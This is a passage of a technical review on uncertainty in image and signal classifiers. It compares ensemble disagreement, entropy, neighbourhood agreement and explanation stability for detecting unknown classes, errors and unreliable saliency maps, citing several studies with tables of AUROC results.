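On an ensemble trained to disagree, their own score had an AUROC of 97.7% on iNaturalist, while mutual information had only 58.6%. Such a large gap is hard to explain, because both scores measure disagreement among the same five outputs. Until someone explains it, the mutual information figure is weak evidence that disagreement in general is poor at detecting unknown classes.

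### Disagreement between logits

*Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) changed what the score compares without changing the training. The experiments used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Drawing a full set of weights 500 times gives 500 slightly different networks from one round of training.

Each of these networks has a logit for the class that the averaged output favours. Raina's main score divides these logits by their total, squares the results, adds them up and takes the reciprocal. It equals the number of networks if they all have the same logit and falls to 1 if one logit dominates, so a low score suggests an unknown class. (A tiny positive number replaces any negative logit.)

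This score can reveal differences that softmax hides. Suppose two ten-class networks have logits of 12 and 30 for "ship" and zero for every other class. Both give "ship" a probability above 0.9999, so their mutual information is almost zero. But the score is 1.7 instead of 2, which shows that the evidence for "ship" is much stronger in one network than in the other.

Raina trained a network on CIFAR-10 and took the unknown images from house numbers, CIFAR-100, scenes and textures. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, mutual information missed an average of 43% of the unknown ones, ensemble entropy 37% and logit disagreement 30%. But on handwritten digits, ensemble entropy did better than logit disagreement for three of the four unknown sets.

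Two features of the CIFAR-10 experiment limit how far its results generalise. Raina started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, so some of the "unknown" objects may not have been entirely new. Raina also multiplied the spread of the last layer's weights by 100 when drawing the networks, to make them vary more, so part of the disagreement came from a setting chosen by hand.

Raina also gives a good reason to measure disagreement. Entropy does not distinguish an ambiguous image from a known class, such as a digit between a 1 and a 7, from an image of an unknown class. But models all trained on similar digits should agree that such a digit is ambiguous, so their mutual information should stay low. The standard digits and CIFAR-10 images in these tests include few ambiguous cases, so this advantage would have little effect on the results.

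### Corrupted images and the results side by side

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, also report good results for disagreement, but their test contained no unknown classes. They compared all 171 pairs of 19 networks on CIFAR images with 18 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. A detector of unknown classes should accept a foggy picture of a truck, so a score that flags corrupted images would raise false alarms.

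Their results still help in choosing a measure. Checking only whether the top classes matched did worse than MSP at every severity. Measures that compared all the probabilities did slightly better than MSP. On CIFAR-10, Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, beat MSP by 0.2 to 0.6 points of AUROC. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence beat MSP by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

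The table gives the average AUROC from each study. The last column shows the entropy or MSP of the averaged output, except in the bottom row, where it shows ordinary MSP.

| Study and disagreement measure | Test images | Disagreement | Entropy or MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis, mutual information | Unknown classes | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Țifrea and colleagues, ordinary ensembles | Unknown classes | 86% | 87% |
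| Țifrea and colleagues, trained to disagree | Unknown classes | 94% | 77% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues, ordinary ensemble | Unknown classes | 59% | 93% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues, trained to disagree | Unknown classes | 96% | 94% |
| Raina, mutual information (CIFAR-10) | Unknown classes | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Raina, logit disagreement (CIFAR-10) | Unknown classes | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| Schirmer and colleagues, Hellinger distance (CIFAR-10) | Corrupted known classes | 72.3% | 71.9% |

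The studies used different networks and images, so only comparisons within a row are fair. For every ordinary ensemble in the table, disagreement detected unknown classes no better than entropy or MSP did. Disagreement did better in both studies that trained the models to disagree. In one of them, comparing it with entropy's 77% exaggerates the gain, because the training also made entropy worse at detecting unknown classes. The gain is seven points over the 87% that entropy achieved on an ordinary ensemble.

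### Eight models and many human labels

On known classes, we can compare disagreement between models with disagreement between people. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight pre-trained networks from the ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 families. They used two datasets in which several people had labelled each test image. CIFAR-10H has 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. FER+ has up to ten labels, chosen from eight expressions, for each of 3,572 photographs of faces.

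| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models agree | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| All the people agree | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Models agree but people do not | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People agree but models do not | 2.6% | 5.2% |

Agreement among the models only weakly predicted agreement among people. On CIFAR-10H, the models were unanimous on 93% of the images that people agreed about and 78% of the images that people disagreed about.

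On CIFAR-10H, the models' average predictive entropy had a rank correlation of 0.36 with human disagreement, slightly higher than the 0.32 for their vote entropy. Vote entropy is zero whenever the models are unanimous, so it can't rank the 83.5% of images on which they all agreed. On FER+, average entropy had a correlation of 0.57. The entropy of a single model had correlations of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+, so averaging over all eight models was only slightly better than using the best one.

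Singh and Pakrashi's description of the 50.4% as a critical failure seems too strong for CIFAR-10H. Unanimity is a much stricter test for 51 people than for eight models. If each person mislabelled 2% of the images at random, at least one of the 51 would dissent on 64% of them, and people actually disagreed on the same share. Some of the actual disagreement wasn't random, since people often confused cats with dogs and deer with horses. But a majority of the models was wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 images in question, so most of these images were probably easy.

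The results on facial expressions in FER+ are more worrying. Of the 1,195 faces on which the models agreed and people did not, the models misclassified 103. Eight networks of three different designs gave the same wrong answer for each of these faces, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the errors.

The study also gives the most direct evidence on how entropy relates to disagreement for known classes. When the eight models' average top probability was above 0.95, their vote entropy was close to zero, at 0.009 on CIFAR-10H and 0.015 on FER+ on a scale from 0 to 1. Confident models almost never contradicted one another, so low output entropy went with agreement. None of these images came from an unknown class, however, and results on ImageNet-O suggest that confident models contradict one another more often on some unknown images.

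### When every model makes the same mistake

Models that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues' network could mistake dogs for cats because both have fur and four legs, and a second network trained on the same classes could do so for the same reason. Both would probably label a dog "cat" with low entropy, so neither entropy nor disagreement would show that the dog is from an unknown class.

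Other confident mistakes depend on what a particular network happened to learn in training. In Carter and colleagues' tests, the few pixels that one network relied on were usually not enough for another network of the same design. If an unknown object contains a pattern that only one network has learned to associate with "truck", another network will probably give a different answer. Disagreement should be able to reveal this kind of mistake.

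Models that share parts of a network are more likely to make the same mistakes. In Rubinstein and colleagues' ordinary ensemble, all the models received the same features from the shared layers. If those features are identical for a new animal and a known one, each model must give both animals the same output, even if the models' last layers differ. Models with separate training data, different designs or different pre-training should share fewer mistakes, although the three model families in Singh and Pakrashi's study still made the same mistake on 103 faces.

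More training data also reduces disagreement, as Li and colleagues pointed out. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Doubling the data roughly halves it, for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. The result applies to models with a well-defined best setting of their parameters, which large neural networks may not have. Detection need not get worse, because halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but a threshold chosen for an earlier version of the ensemble would flag far fewer images after retraining on more data.

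A developer who already runs an ensemble can compute average entropy and mutual information from the same outputs and set a threshold for each. Average entropy would catch images on which all the models are uncertain, and mutual information would catch some on which they confidently predict different classes. But if each threshold flags 5% of known images, the two together could flag up to 10%. Keeping the total at 5% means making both stricter, and average entropy would then miss some unknown images that it now catches. With an ordinary ensemble, adding mutual information is worthwhile only if confident disagreements are common among the unknown images, as they seem to be in ImageNet-O.

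## How is disagreement measured when the models' labels differ?

The most practical method is to check, without using the labels, whether the models place a new image near the same reference images. Other methods compare the visual patterns that the models have learned, or generate images on which the models differ, but these reveal more about the models than about any single image. Apparently, no one has published a test of whether any of these kinds of disagreement rises with output entropy when the label sets differ.

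### Different labels that don't conflict

A model trained on dog breeds may label a photograph "beagle" while a model trained on kinds of places labels it "kennel". Both labels are right if the photograph shows a beagle in a kennel. We can call this a disagreement only if we know that the two labels can't both be true of the same picture.

Labels can also differ only in detail. In an example from *Arbor* (2026), one dataset labels images "container ship" and another labels the same kind of image "cargo ship". A container ship is a type of cargo ship, so the grouping described earlier makes the two labels comparable, but it can also hide a mistake. If the image shows a bulk carrier, another type of cargo ship, "container ship" is wrong but still counts as agreement once it is converted to "cargo ship". Grouping doesn't help with "beagle" and "kennel", since neither is a type of the other.

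The measures of disagreement in the last section all need a shared list of classes. *Delta divergence* (2016), which proposes another such measure, describes the task as comparing two probability distributions over the same possible answers. Joining the label lists of the breed model and the place model, and giving each model a probability of zero for the other's classes, would create a shared list but wouldn't show which photographs the models disagree about. For every photograph, the total variation distance would be 1 and the mutual information 0.69 nats, the highest possible values for two models.

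### Comparing nearest neighbours

We can't directly compare the feature vectors of two networks, which may have different numbers of entries and describe an image in different ways. But we can give both networks the same collection of reference images and find the ones whose vectors are most similar to the new image's vector under each network. Neighbourhood agreement is the share of these nearest images that the two networks have in common:

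agreement = (number of shared neighbours) / k

where k is the number of nearest images we take from each network. Suppose k is 5, and the nearest reference images to the beagle photograph are numbers 3, 8, 21, 40 and 77 for one network and 8, 15, 40, 62 and 90 for the other. They share numbers 8 and 40, so the agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. The reference images don't need labels.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, applied this measure to CLIP, which learned to match images with text; DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and ViT-21K, a vision transformer trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K. The reference collection was the ImageNet-1K training set, with 1,281,167 images, and k was 50. For each new image, they averaged CLIP's overlaps with DINOv2 and ViT-21K. Two random sets of 50 images from this collection would almost never share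 an image, so even an agreement of 0.1 is far above chance.

One test of whether agreement is related to correct answers used a linear probe for each model, a simple classifier trained on that model's features. The probes all use the ImageNet labels, even though the models' own labels differ. In a set of 10,000 images, all three probes were right on 24.1% of the images with an agreement below 0.10 and 68.3% of those with an agreement of at least 0.40.

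That difference is large, but it exaggerates how much we can learn about one model from agreement, because a single wrong probe fails the test. If the probes made their mistakes independently, individual accuracies of about 62% and 88% would produce the same two figures.

A second test, on nine other datasets including aircraft, food, textures and satellite pictures, gave a weaker result. Ma and colleagues compared disagreement (one minus agreement) with the squared error, or Brier score, of a CLIP probe's probabilities. The average Kendall rank correlation was 0.18, ranging from 0.09 for cars and satellite pictures to 0.32 for food. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.18 means that for two random images, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 59% of the time.

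The study mainly aimed to avoid running all three models, so Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict neighbourhood agreement from CLIP's features alone. On ImageNet, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured agreement. On the nine other datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.405 for satellite pictures to 0.661 for aircraft. These correlations don't measure how well agreement predicts correct answers.

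The estimates were also less accurate on badly damaged images. The correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.39 as Ma and colleagues added more random noise to ImageNet pictures. The shortcut may therefore be least reliable on very unfamiliar images, where a user would most want a warning. Even so, predicted disagreement correlated slightly more strongly with the probe's error, on average, than measured disagreement did (0.21 compared with 0.18), perhaps because training removed some of the measurement noise.

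Two models can get a low score even when they agree about what an image shows. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class. Suppose two networks both place a new beagle photograph among the training beagles, but the 50 nearest beagles in each network are random. The two sets of 50 would share about two photographs, for an agreement of only 0.04.

A high agreement score also doesn't mean that an image is familiar. For an animal missing from the reference collection, the 50 nearest neighbours might be the same fox images under both networks. Ma and colleagues did not test how well agreement separates known from unknown classes, so there is no AUROC to compare with those for entropy.

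### Checking a classifier against a larger model

Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, had already used nearest neighbours to check an ordinary classifier against large pre-trained models. Their score also accounts for the neighbours' order. It takes the k training images nearest to the new image under the classifier and gives each one more credit the nearer it ranks under the larger model.

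Suppose k is 2 and the classifier's nearest images are A and B. If the larger model ranks A first and B third, simple overlap is 0.5 because B is outside the top two, while Deng and colleagues' score is 0.92. If B drops to 100th place, the overlap is still 0.5 but the score falls to 0.71. The score therefore gives near misses more credit than simple overlap does.

On ImageNet, predictions with higher agreement were more often correct. Deng and colleagues used agreement to adjust the classifier's confidence in its prediction for each image and measured how well the adjusted confidence separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. The table compares the adjusted confidence with entropy and with ordinary temperature scaling, which makes the same adjustment for every image. The larger models were a version of CLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K.

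| Test images | Classifier | Entropy AUROC | Temperature scaling | Scaling with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 93.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 96.4% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | ResNet-50 | 78.0% | 78.1% | 92.8% |
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 84.8% | 85.9% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 81.9% | 86.4% | 87.4% |

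Agreement helped most on corrupted images and made almost no difference for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. All these images belong to known classes, so the results concern misclassification rather than unknown classes. Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model. Pre-trained models whose features were better suited to classifying a dataset were also more useful for finding a classifier's mistakes on it.

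Models pre-trained on the same data tended to give similar agreement scores, even when their designs differed. A model with different training data is therefore a better choice for comparison, if it performs about as well.

Deng and colleagues also found that individual images with low agreement tended to be complex or to contain several objects, while those with high agreement usually had one prominent object. For the picture of the beagle in the kennel, one network's nearest images might be other beagles and the other network's might be other kennels, so agreement would be low even though neither network had made a mistake. Comparing neighbours doesn't require shared labels, but it can't show whether two models differ about the same object or respond to different ones.

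### Finding a concept that one model lacks

Neighbourhood agreement measures how much two models agree but doesn't show why they differ. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) developed RSVC, a method for finding visual patterns that one network has learned and another has not.

RSVC works on one class at a time, such as "barbell". It takes the images that a network labels "barbell", cuts them into patches and records the network's activations (the outputs of one of its layers) for each patch. It then approximates these activations as mixtures of ten recurring patterns, called concepts. One concept might be strong in patches with weight plates and another in patches with hands. A person can interpret a concept by looking at the patches in which it is strongest.

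Next, a linear formula is used to estimate each concept's strength from the other network's activations. The test patches come from images that either network labels "barbell". If the estimates correlate closely with the true strengths, the other network has learned something equivalent, but if the correlation is near zero, it probably hasn't.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two ResNet-18 networks to identify birds and added a small pink square to some of the training pictures. For one network, the square appeared in 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, and in no others. For the other, it appeared in half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify any of them. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, and when it estimated that concept from the second, the correlation was near zero. Both networks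 classified about 34% of the test pictures correctly, so their overall accuracy did not reveal the difference.

Two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, showed a more natural difference. The ResNet-50 had a concept that was strong in pictures of hands lifting a barbell. The transformer's estimates of that concept's strength were too high for pictures dominated by weight plates and too low for pictures with people, which suggests that the transformer had no separate feature for hands lifting weights.

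Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's true strengths in one network with the other network's estimates. Poor estimates changed the first network's predictions if the concept was important to its decisions, but otherwise had little effect.

The networks in each of these comparisons had the same labels. But the linear formula uses only activations, so RSVC could in principle compare the breed model with the place model, using all the images that the first labels "beagle" or the second labels "kennel". The comparison might show that the breed model has no concept for wire fencing. This would help explain why the two models give different labels, but it wouldn't provide a disagreement score for a particular photograph. A low correlation also wouldn't prove that the concept is missing, because a network may hold the information in a form that a linear formula can't extract.

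### Generating pictures that divide two models

Two models may agree on every picture in a test set and still differ on pictures outside it. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) search for such pictures with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from random noise and a text prompt.

They choose a class, such as "waffle iron", and start with the prompt "a photograph of a waffle iron". They then repeatedly adjust the noise and the program's numerical version of the prompt to increase

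p₁(waffle iron) − p₂(waffle iron)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the class. If the classifiers give a picture 0.95 and 0.05, the difference is 0.90. Because the generator has learned from real images, the results usually look like plausible pictures rather than meaningless noise.

One comparison was between an ordinary ImageNet classifier and CLIP. CLIP has no fixed label set. A user supplies a list of class names, and CLIP chooses the name whose text features best match the image. Giving CLIP the other classifier's class names therefore seems like an easy way to avoid the problem of different labels.

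But two models that share a list of names may still apply them to different things. CLIP labelled plain waffles "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues found real photographs that caused the same errors. CLIP also labelled 14% of the viaduct images in ImageNet's validation set "steel arch bridge", apparently because of the shape of the viaducts' arches.

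Another comparison produced an image of an empty wine glass, which one ImageNet classifier labelled "goblet" and another labelled "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong because the image shows no object from the label set. The two models therefore disagree about an image from an unknown class.

The method requires a class that both models have, so it can't be applied directly to "beagle" and "kennel". It also can't show how often models disagree, because it searches for the most extreme cases. The 14% for viaducts came instead from counting errors on real images.

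### Predictions scattered over many classes

We can also look at how widely one model's predictions scatter across images that people would give the same name. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) did this in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* with 100 microscope images and 100 images of rangoli, a South Asian art form made of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. They gave the images to two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2.

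| Images | Most common label, ResNet-50 | Most common label, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoli | 22% of images | 14% of images |
| Microscopy | 15% of images | 12% of images |

The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the rangoli and microscope images, compared with 89% to 99% of the images from familiar classes (cats, dogs and cars). Part of this gap may come from the counting, because Ponde and colleagues merged breeds and car types into broader groups for the familiar images. The networks' internal features were also less consistent for rangoli and microscope images than for the familiar classes.

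Scatter across images is different from entropy on each image, so it doesn't show that the networks were uncertain about these images. If a network assigns 100 rangoli images to 100 different classes, each with a probability of 1, every image has an entropy of zero. The table compares this case with two others.

| Outputs for 100 images | Average entropy per image | Entropy of the average output | Images with the most common label |
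|---|---|---|---|
| Each certain of a different class | 0 | 4.61 nats | 1% |
| Each certain of the same class | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Each spread almost evenly over 100 classes, with the same class just ahead | 4.61 nats | 4.61 nats | 100% |

In the last case, the network is as uncertain as it can be among those 100 classes, but its top label never changes, so counting top labels would make it look perfectly consistent. Ponde and colleagues did not report the entropy of the softmax outputs, so we don't know whether the networks were confident about individual rangoli images.

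We also can't tell from scatter whether the two networks disagreed. If their labels for rangoli were unrelated, they could match on at most 14% of the images, because MobileNetV2 gave no label more often than that. But both networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs and may rely on similar cues. If both labelled a rangoli with petals "daisy" and a round one "plate", their predictions would be scattered without any disagreement. Only an image-by-image comparison could show whether they disagreed, and the study doesn't include one.

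Measuring scatter doesn't require two models to share labels, so we could check whether the breed model and the place model both label rangoli images inconsistently. But someone first has to collect a group of images of the same kind, so scatter is more useful for testing a model before deployment than for flagging a single photograph.

### The missing link with entropy

No study appears to report a correlation between output entropy and disagreement across label sets, but some of these results give indirect evidence. In Ma and colleagues' test, Brier scores were slightly higher when models disagreed more. For a well-calibrated classifier, the expected Brier score of an image is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which, like entropy, is zero for a certain prediction and highest for a uniform one. Disagreement therefore probably has a weak positive correlation with entropy on known classes. The correlation could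 be even weaker than the Brier scores would indicate, because a confident mistake has a high Brier score but low entropy.

Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that agreement and entropy are far from interchangeable. Adding agreement to the classifier's own probabilities raised AUROC from 78% to 93% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which would be unlikely if agreement only repeated the information in those probabilities. Adding it brought no improvement for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and that result is harder to interpret. Agreement may have duplicated the information in the probabilities, or it may have contained little useful information about that classifier's mistakes.

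The closest evidence on unknown classes comes from ordinary ensembles, whose members share a label set and tend to become uncertain together. Models with different label sets may behave differently when an object's class is in one model's label set but not the other's, as with the keyboard in an earlier example.

Researchers could test this with existing models by ranking each image's entropy against the entropies of the model's known images, measuring neighbourhood agreement on the same images, and correlating the two separately for known and unknown classes. Combining the groups could be misleading. If unknown images had higher entropy and lower agreement on average, the combined data would show a correlation even if entropy didn't predict which unknown images the models disagreed on.

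## Does entropy show when an explanation is unreliable?

Entropy can indicate that a prediction is doubtful, and an explanation of a wrong prediction won't help anyone identify the object. But entropy is a poor guide to whether an attribution map correctly describes how the network reached its output, or whether the map would stay similar after a small change to the image. Most of the evidence comes from known classes under changed conditions. For unknown classes, this conclusion comes mainly from combining separate results.

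### Faithful maps of meaningless predictions

Suppose a network trained only on bird species labels a picture of a red pepper "scarlet tanager". The attribution map highlights the pepper's glossy side, and covering that side sharply lowers the probability of that label. The map faithfully shows what the network relied on, even though no part of the pepper is evidence for a tanager.

A developer could still learn from this map that a patch of shiny red is enough to produce the label "scarlet tanager". But neither this map nor a more faithful one would help a user who wants to know what the picture shows, and the user may even take the neat highlight as a reason to believe the label.

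Wrong answers on known classes raise the same problem. Idowu and Almasoud (2023), in *Uncertainty in AI*, gave ResNet-50 a computer-generated picture of a snail in a graduation cap, and the network labelled it "rhinoceros beetle". They suggest, based on the saliency map, that the network may have mistaken the edge of the cap for a horn or a hind leg. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by covering the edge of the cap, and people can invent a similar explanation for almost any highlighted region.

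An explanation can be unreliable because it misdescribes the network, changes when nothing important has changed, or correctly describes a network whose answer is wrong. Entropy depends only on the output probabilities, so it relates most directly to whether the answer is wrong.

### How to score an explanation

The usual tests of faithfulness are deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, we remove parts of the image from most to least important according to the map, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. In an insertion test, we start with a blank image and restore the parts in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

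Suppose a map divides a picture into four parts and ranks them A, B, C, D:

| Parts removed or restored | Probability in deletion test | Probability in insertion test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.23 | 0.69 |

A map with the opposite ranking would swap the two areas, scoring 0.69 for deletion and 0.23 for insertion.

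Both scores also depend on the network's initial confidence. If every probability in the table were a third as large, deletion would be 0.08 and insertion 0.23. Insertion would look much worse and deletion would look better, even though the map would rank the parts just as well. Images from unknown classes tend to have lower top probabilities, so their insertion scores should be lower even when their maps are equally good. A correlation between entropy and raw insertion scores would therefore be weak evidence that entropy detects bad maps. Dividing each score by the initial probability would remove much of the effect.

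What replaces a removed part also matters. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) explained a classifier of electrical signals by replacing short stretches of the signal with zeros. One class is an interruption, where the voltage drops almost to zero. Replacing that stretch with zeros hardly changes the signal, so the map gives little weight to the part that defines the class. Covering a black cat in an image with a black square would cause the same problem.

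To measure stability, we make a small change to the input or the network, explain the prediction again, and compare the maps. We can correlate two maps or, with many maps, measure the spread of the scores that each part of the input receives, called the explanation dispersion.

Other measures compare a map with a region someone has marked. One is the share of the attribution inside the region. Another is the hit rate, the proportion of maps whose highest point lies inside the region. A third, intersection over union, takes the highest-scoring part of the map, equal in area to the region, and divides its overlap with the region by the total area the two cover. None of these has a clear meaning for the pepper, since that picture has no tanager to outline.

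These measures can rank explanation methods differently. On 300 electrical signals, Chen and colleagues compared occlusion (the covering method) with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME put more of its attribution inside the disturbed part of the signal (75%, against 67% for occlusion) but had a lower intersection over union (64% against 72%). The two methods had almost identical deletion and insertion scores. So anyone who claims that entropy tracks "explanation quality" has to say which measure they mean.

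### Maps that ignore what the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues warned that a saliency map can look convincing without depending on the network's training at all. Some methods highlight visually striking regions regardless of what the model has learned, according to *Saliency Maps*, an online introduction to the subject.

The test replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. A fully randomised network has learned no classes, so peppers are no more an unknown class for it than tanagers are. If a method gives nearly the same map for the trained and randomised networks, the map can't depend on which classes were in the training set, so it can't show that peppers were missing. A simple edge detector is an extreme example, because it would outline the pepper sharply whatever network we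 used.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a version of this test on two networks. They used Grad-CAM, a common method that builds a coarse map from the network's late features, giving more weight to features that raise the score of the chosen class. After they randomised the final layer, the average correlation between old and new maps was 0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other, so Grad-CAM passed. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the trained weights, and the same maps were poor at revealing wrong predictions.

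### Why low entropy doesn't guarantee a good map

High entropy can make a map unstable. If a network gives an image 0.51 for "bird" and 0.49 for "frog", a slight blur could reverse the order, and a program that always explains the top class would switch from the evidence for "bird" to the evidence for "frog". The maps before and after the blur might look completely different even if the map for each class had hardly changed. High entropy would be some warning of this, since near-ties always have fairly high entropy.

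Very low entropy can cause a different problem, because covering part of an image can then change the logits a lot but the softmax probabilities very little. The table shows two images for a network with two classes. In both, covering an important patch reduces the gap between the logits by 4.

| | Logit gap before and after | Probability before and after | Drop shown on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
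| Uncertain image | 2, then −2 | 0.88, then 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Confident image | 12, then 8 | 0.99999, then 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The patch affects the logits of both images equally, but it barely shows on the second map. If a program then rescales that map to fill the colour range, tiny differences elsewhere could look important. Measuring the drop in the logit gap instead of the drop in probability would avoid this.

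Tests on text also found cases where a map was more informative than entropy. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, altered words in the inputs to several language models. They measured softmax entropy and the stability of the maps, which they defined as the correlation between maps before and after altering 5% of the words. Replacing letters with digits sharply lowered the accuracy of one model, BERT, but raised its entropy little or not at all. The same kind of change had a relatively large effect on the maps, so unstable maps could reveal a problem that entropy missed. Altering words is very different from altering pixels, so this result is only suggestive for images.

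### Electrical signals with two kinds of shift

Chen and colleagues make the most direct comparison between entropy and explanation dispersion, using voltage waveforms rather than photographs. Their network sorts each waveform into one of 16 classes, such as a sag (a temporary drop in voltage), a swell or no disturbance. Trained on simulated signals, it classified 98% of simulated test signals correctly.

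Chen and colleagues created 100 slightly different versions of the trained network, without retraining it, by drawing new weights from a bell curve around the original ones. The width of the curve depends on how tightly the training data constrain each weight. Each version produced a prediction and an occlusion map. At every moment in the signal, the researchers measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 100 importance scores. The average gap is their main measure of explanation dispersion.

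The next experiment tested which measure could separate shifted signals from ordinary ones. Two sets of signals had a mains frequency of 47 or 52 Hz instead of 50 Hz, and a third set came from recordings of a real power network. The table shows the AUROC for each measure.

| Shifted signals | Entropy | Mutual information | Explanation dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 Hz | 73.0% | 64.9% | 53.6% |
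| 52 Hz | 79.5% | 69.5% | 48.3% |
| Real recordings | 61.4% | 55.0% | 73.4% |

Changing the frequency made the predictions less certain but left explanation dispersion almost unchanged. On real recordings, the network's predictions mostly stayed confident, while average dispersion rose from 0.111 to 0.200. A user relying on entropy alone would have missed much of the instability in the explanations. Mutual information between the 100 versions did worse than entropy in every case, as it did for ordinary image ensembles.

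The test has 150 ordinary signals, 150 at each wrong frequency and 104 real ones. If the signals were independent, each AUROC for the real recordings would have a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the 12-point difference between dispersion and entropy is probably not due to chance. But the real set includes up to four stretches from each recording, so the uncertainty is larger. With only three shifted sets, we also can't tell whether real recordings in general disrupt explanations more than predictions.

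Dispersion isn't a dependable measure of the network's accuracy. Chen and colleagues added random noise at three levels. The weakest noise cut accuracy from 98% to 50% and raised dispersion from 0.117 to 0.138. The middle level cut accuracy further, to 30%, but dispersion fell slightly, to 0.134. At the strongest level, accuracy was 12% and dispersion was 0.155.

Noise also affected where the maps placed attribution. At the strongest noise level, 91% of the attribution lay inside the disturbed part of the signal when the network was right and 55% when it was wrong. This gap may not mean that wrong predictions come with worse maps, because many disturbances fill almost the whole waveform, and any map of those signals scores close to 100%. If the network's few correct answers were mostly on such signals, the gap would appear even if the maps were no better. The maps for wrong predictions also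 explained the true class instead of the one the network chose, so they don't show why the network made its mistake.

These shifts all change the conditions, while the true disturbances still belong to the classes the network learned. The experiment shows that entropy and the instability of explanations do not always change together, but an unknown kind of disturbance might behave like the wrong frequencies, the real recordings, or neither.

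### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether maps could reveal a classifier's mistakes better than its own confidence. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each X-ray could be checked for up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, which gave 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and site.

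Their main measure of a map is anatomical enrichment, the share of the attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of an X-ray and receives 90% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1.

Before the analysis, they hypothesized that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that false alarms would have less concentrated maps than correct flags, and that adding enrichment to the network's confidence would improve detection of mistakes at new hospitals.

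Their results support the first hypothesis for DenseNet-121 within individual findings. Maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For the transformer, maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others. A change in the maps could therefore indicate that the images had changed in some way, but not whether a particular decision was wrong.

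The other two hypotheses mostly failed. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct flags from false alarms with DenseNet-121. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that combined the network's confidence with a check on whether its output changed when the X-ray was mirrored.

| Hospital | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
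| NIH | 64.6% | 48.4% | +0.2 points |
| Stanford | 60.7% | 48.7% | −0.9 points |
| Hanoi | 68.5% | 61.8% | −2.3 points |

Enrichment was nearly useless at the first two sites. It was more informative in Hanoi, but adding it there made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted the detector on NIH patients, for whom more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence. The detector therefore treated concentration as a sign of error, even though more concentrated maps were more likely to be right in Hanoi. The results rule out a gain of more than 1.1 points from adding enrichment for either network at any of the three sites.

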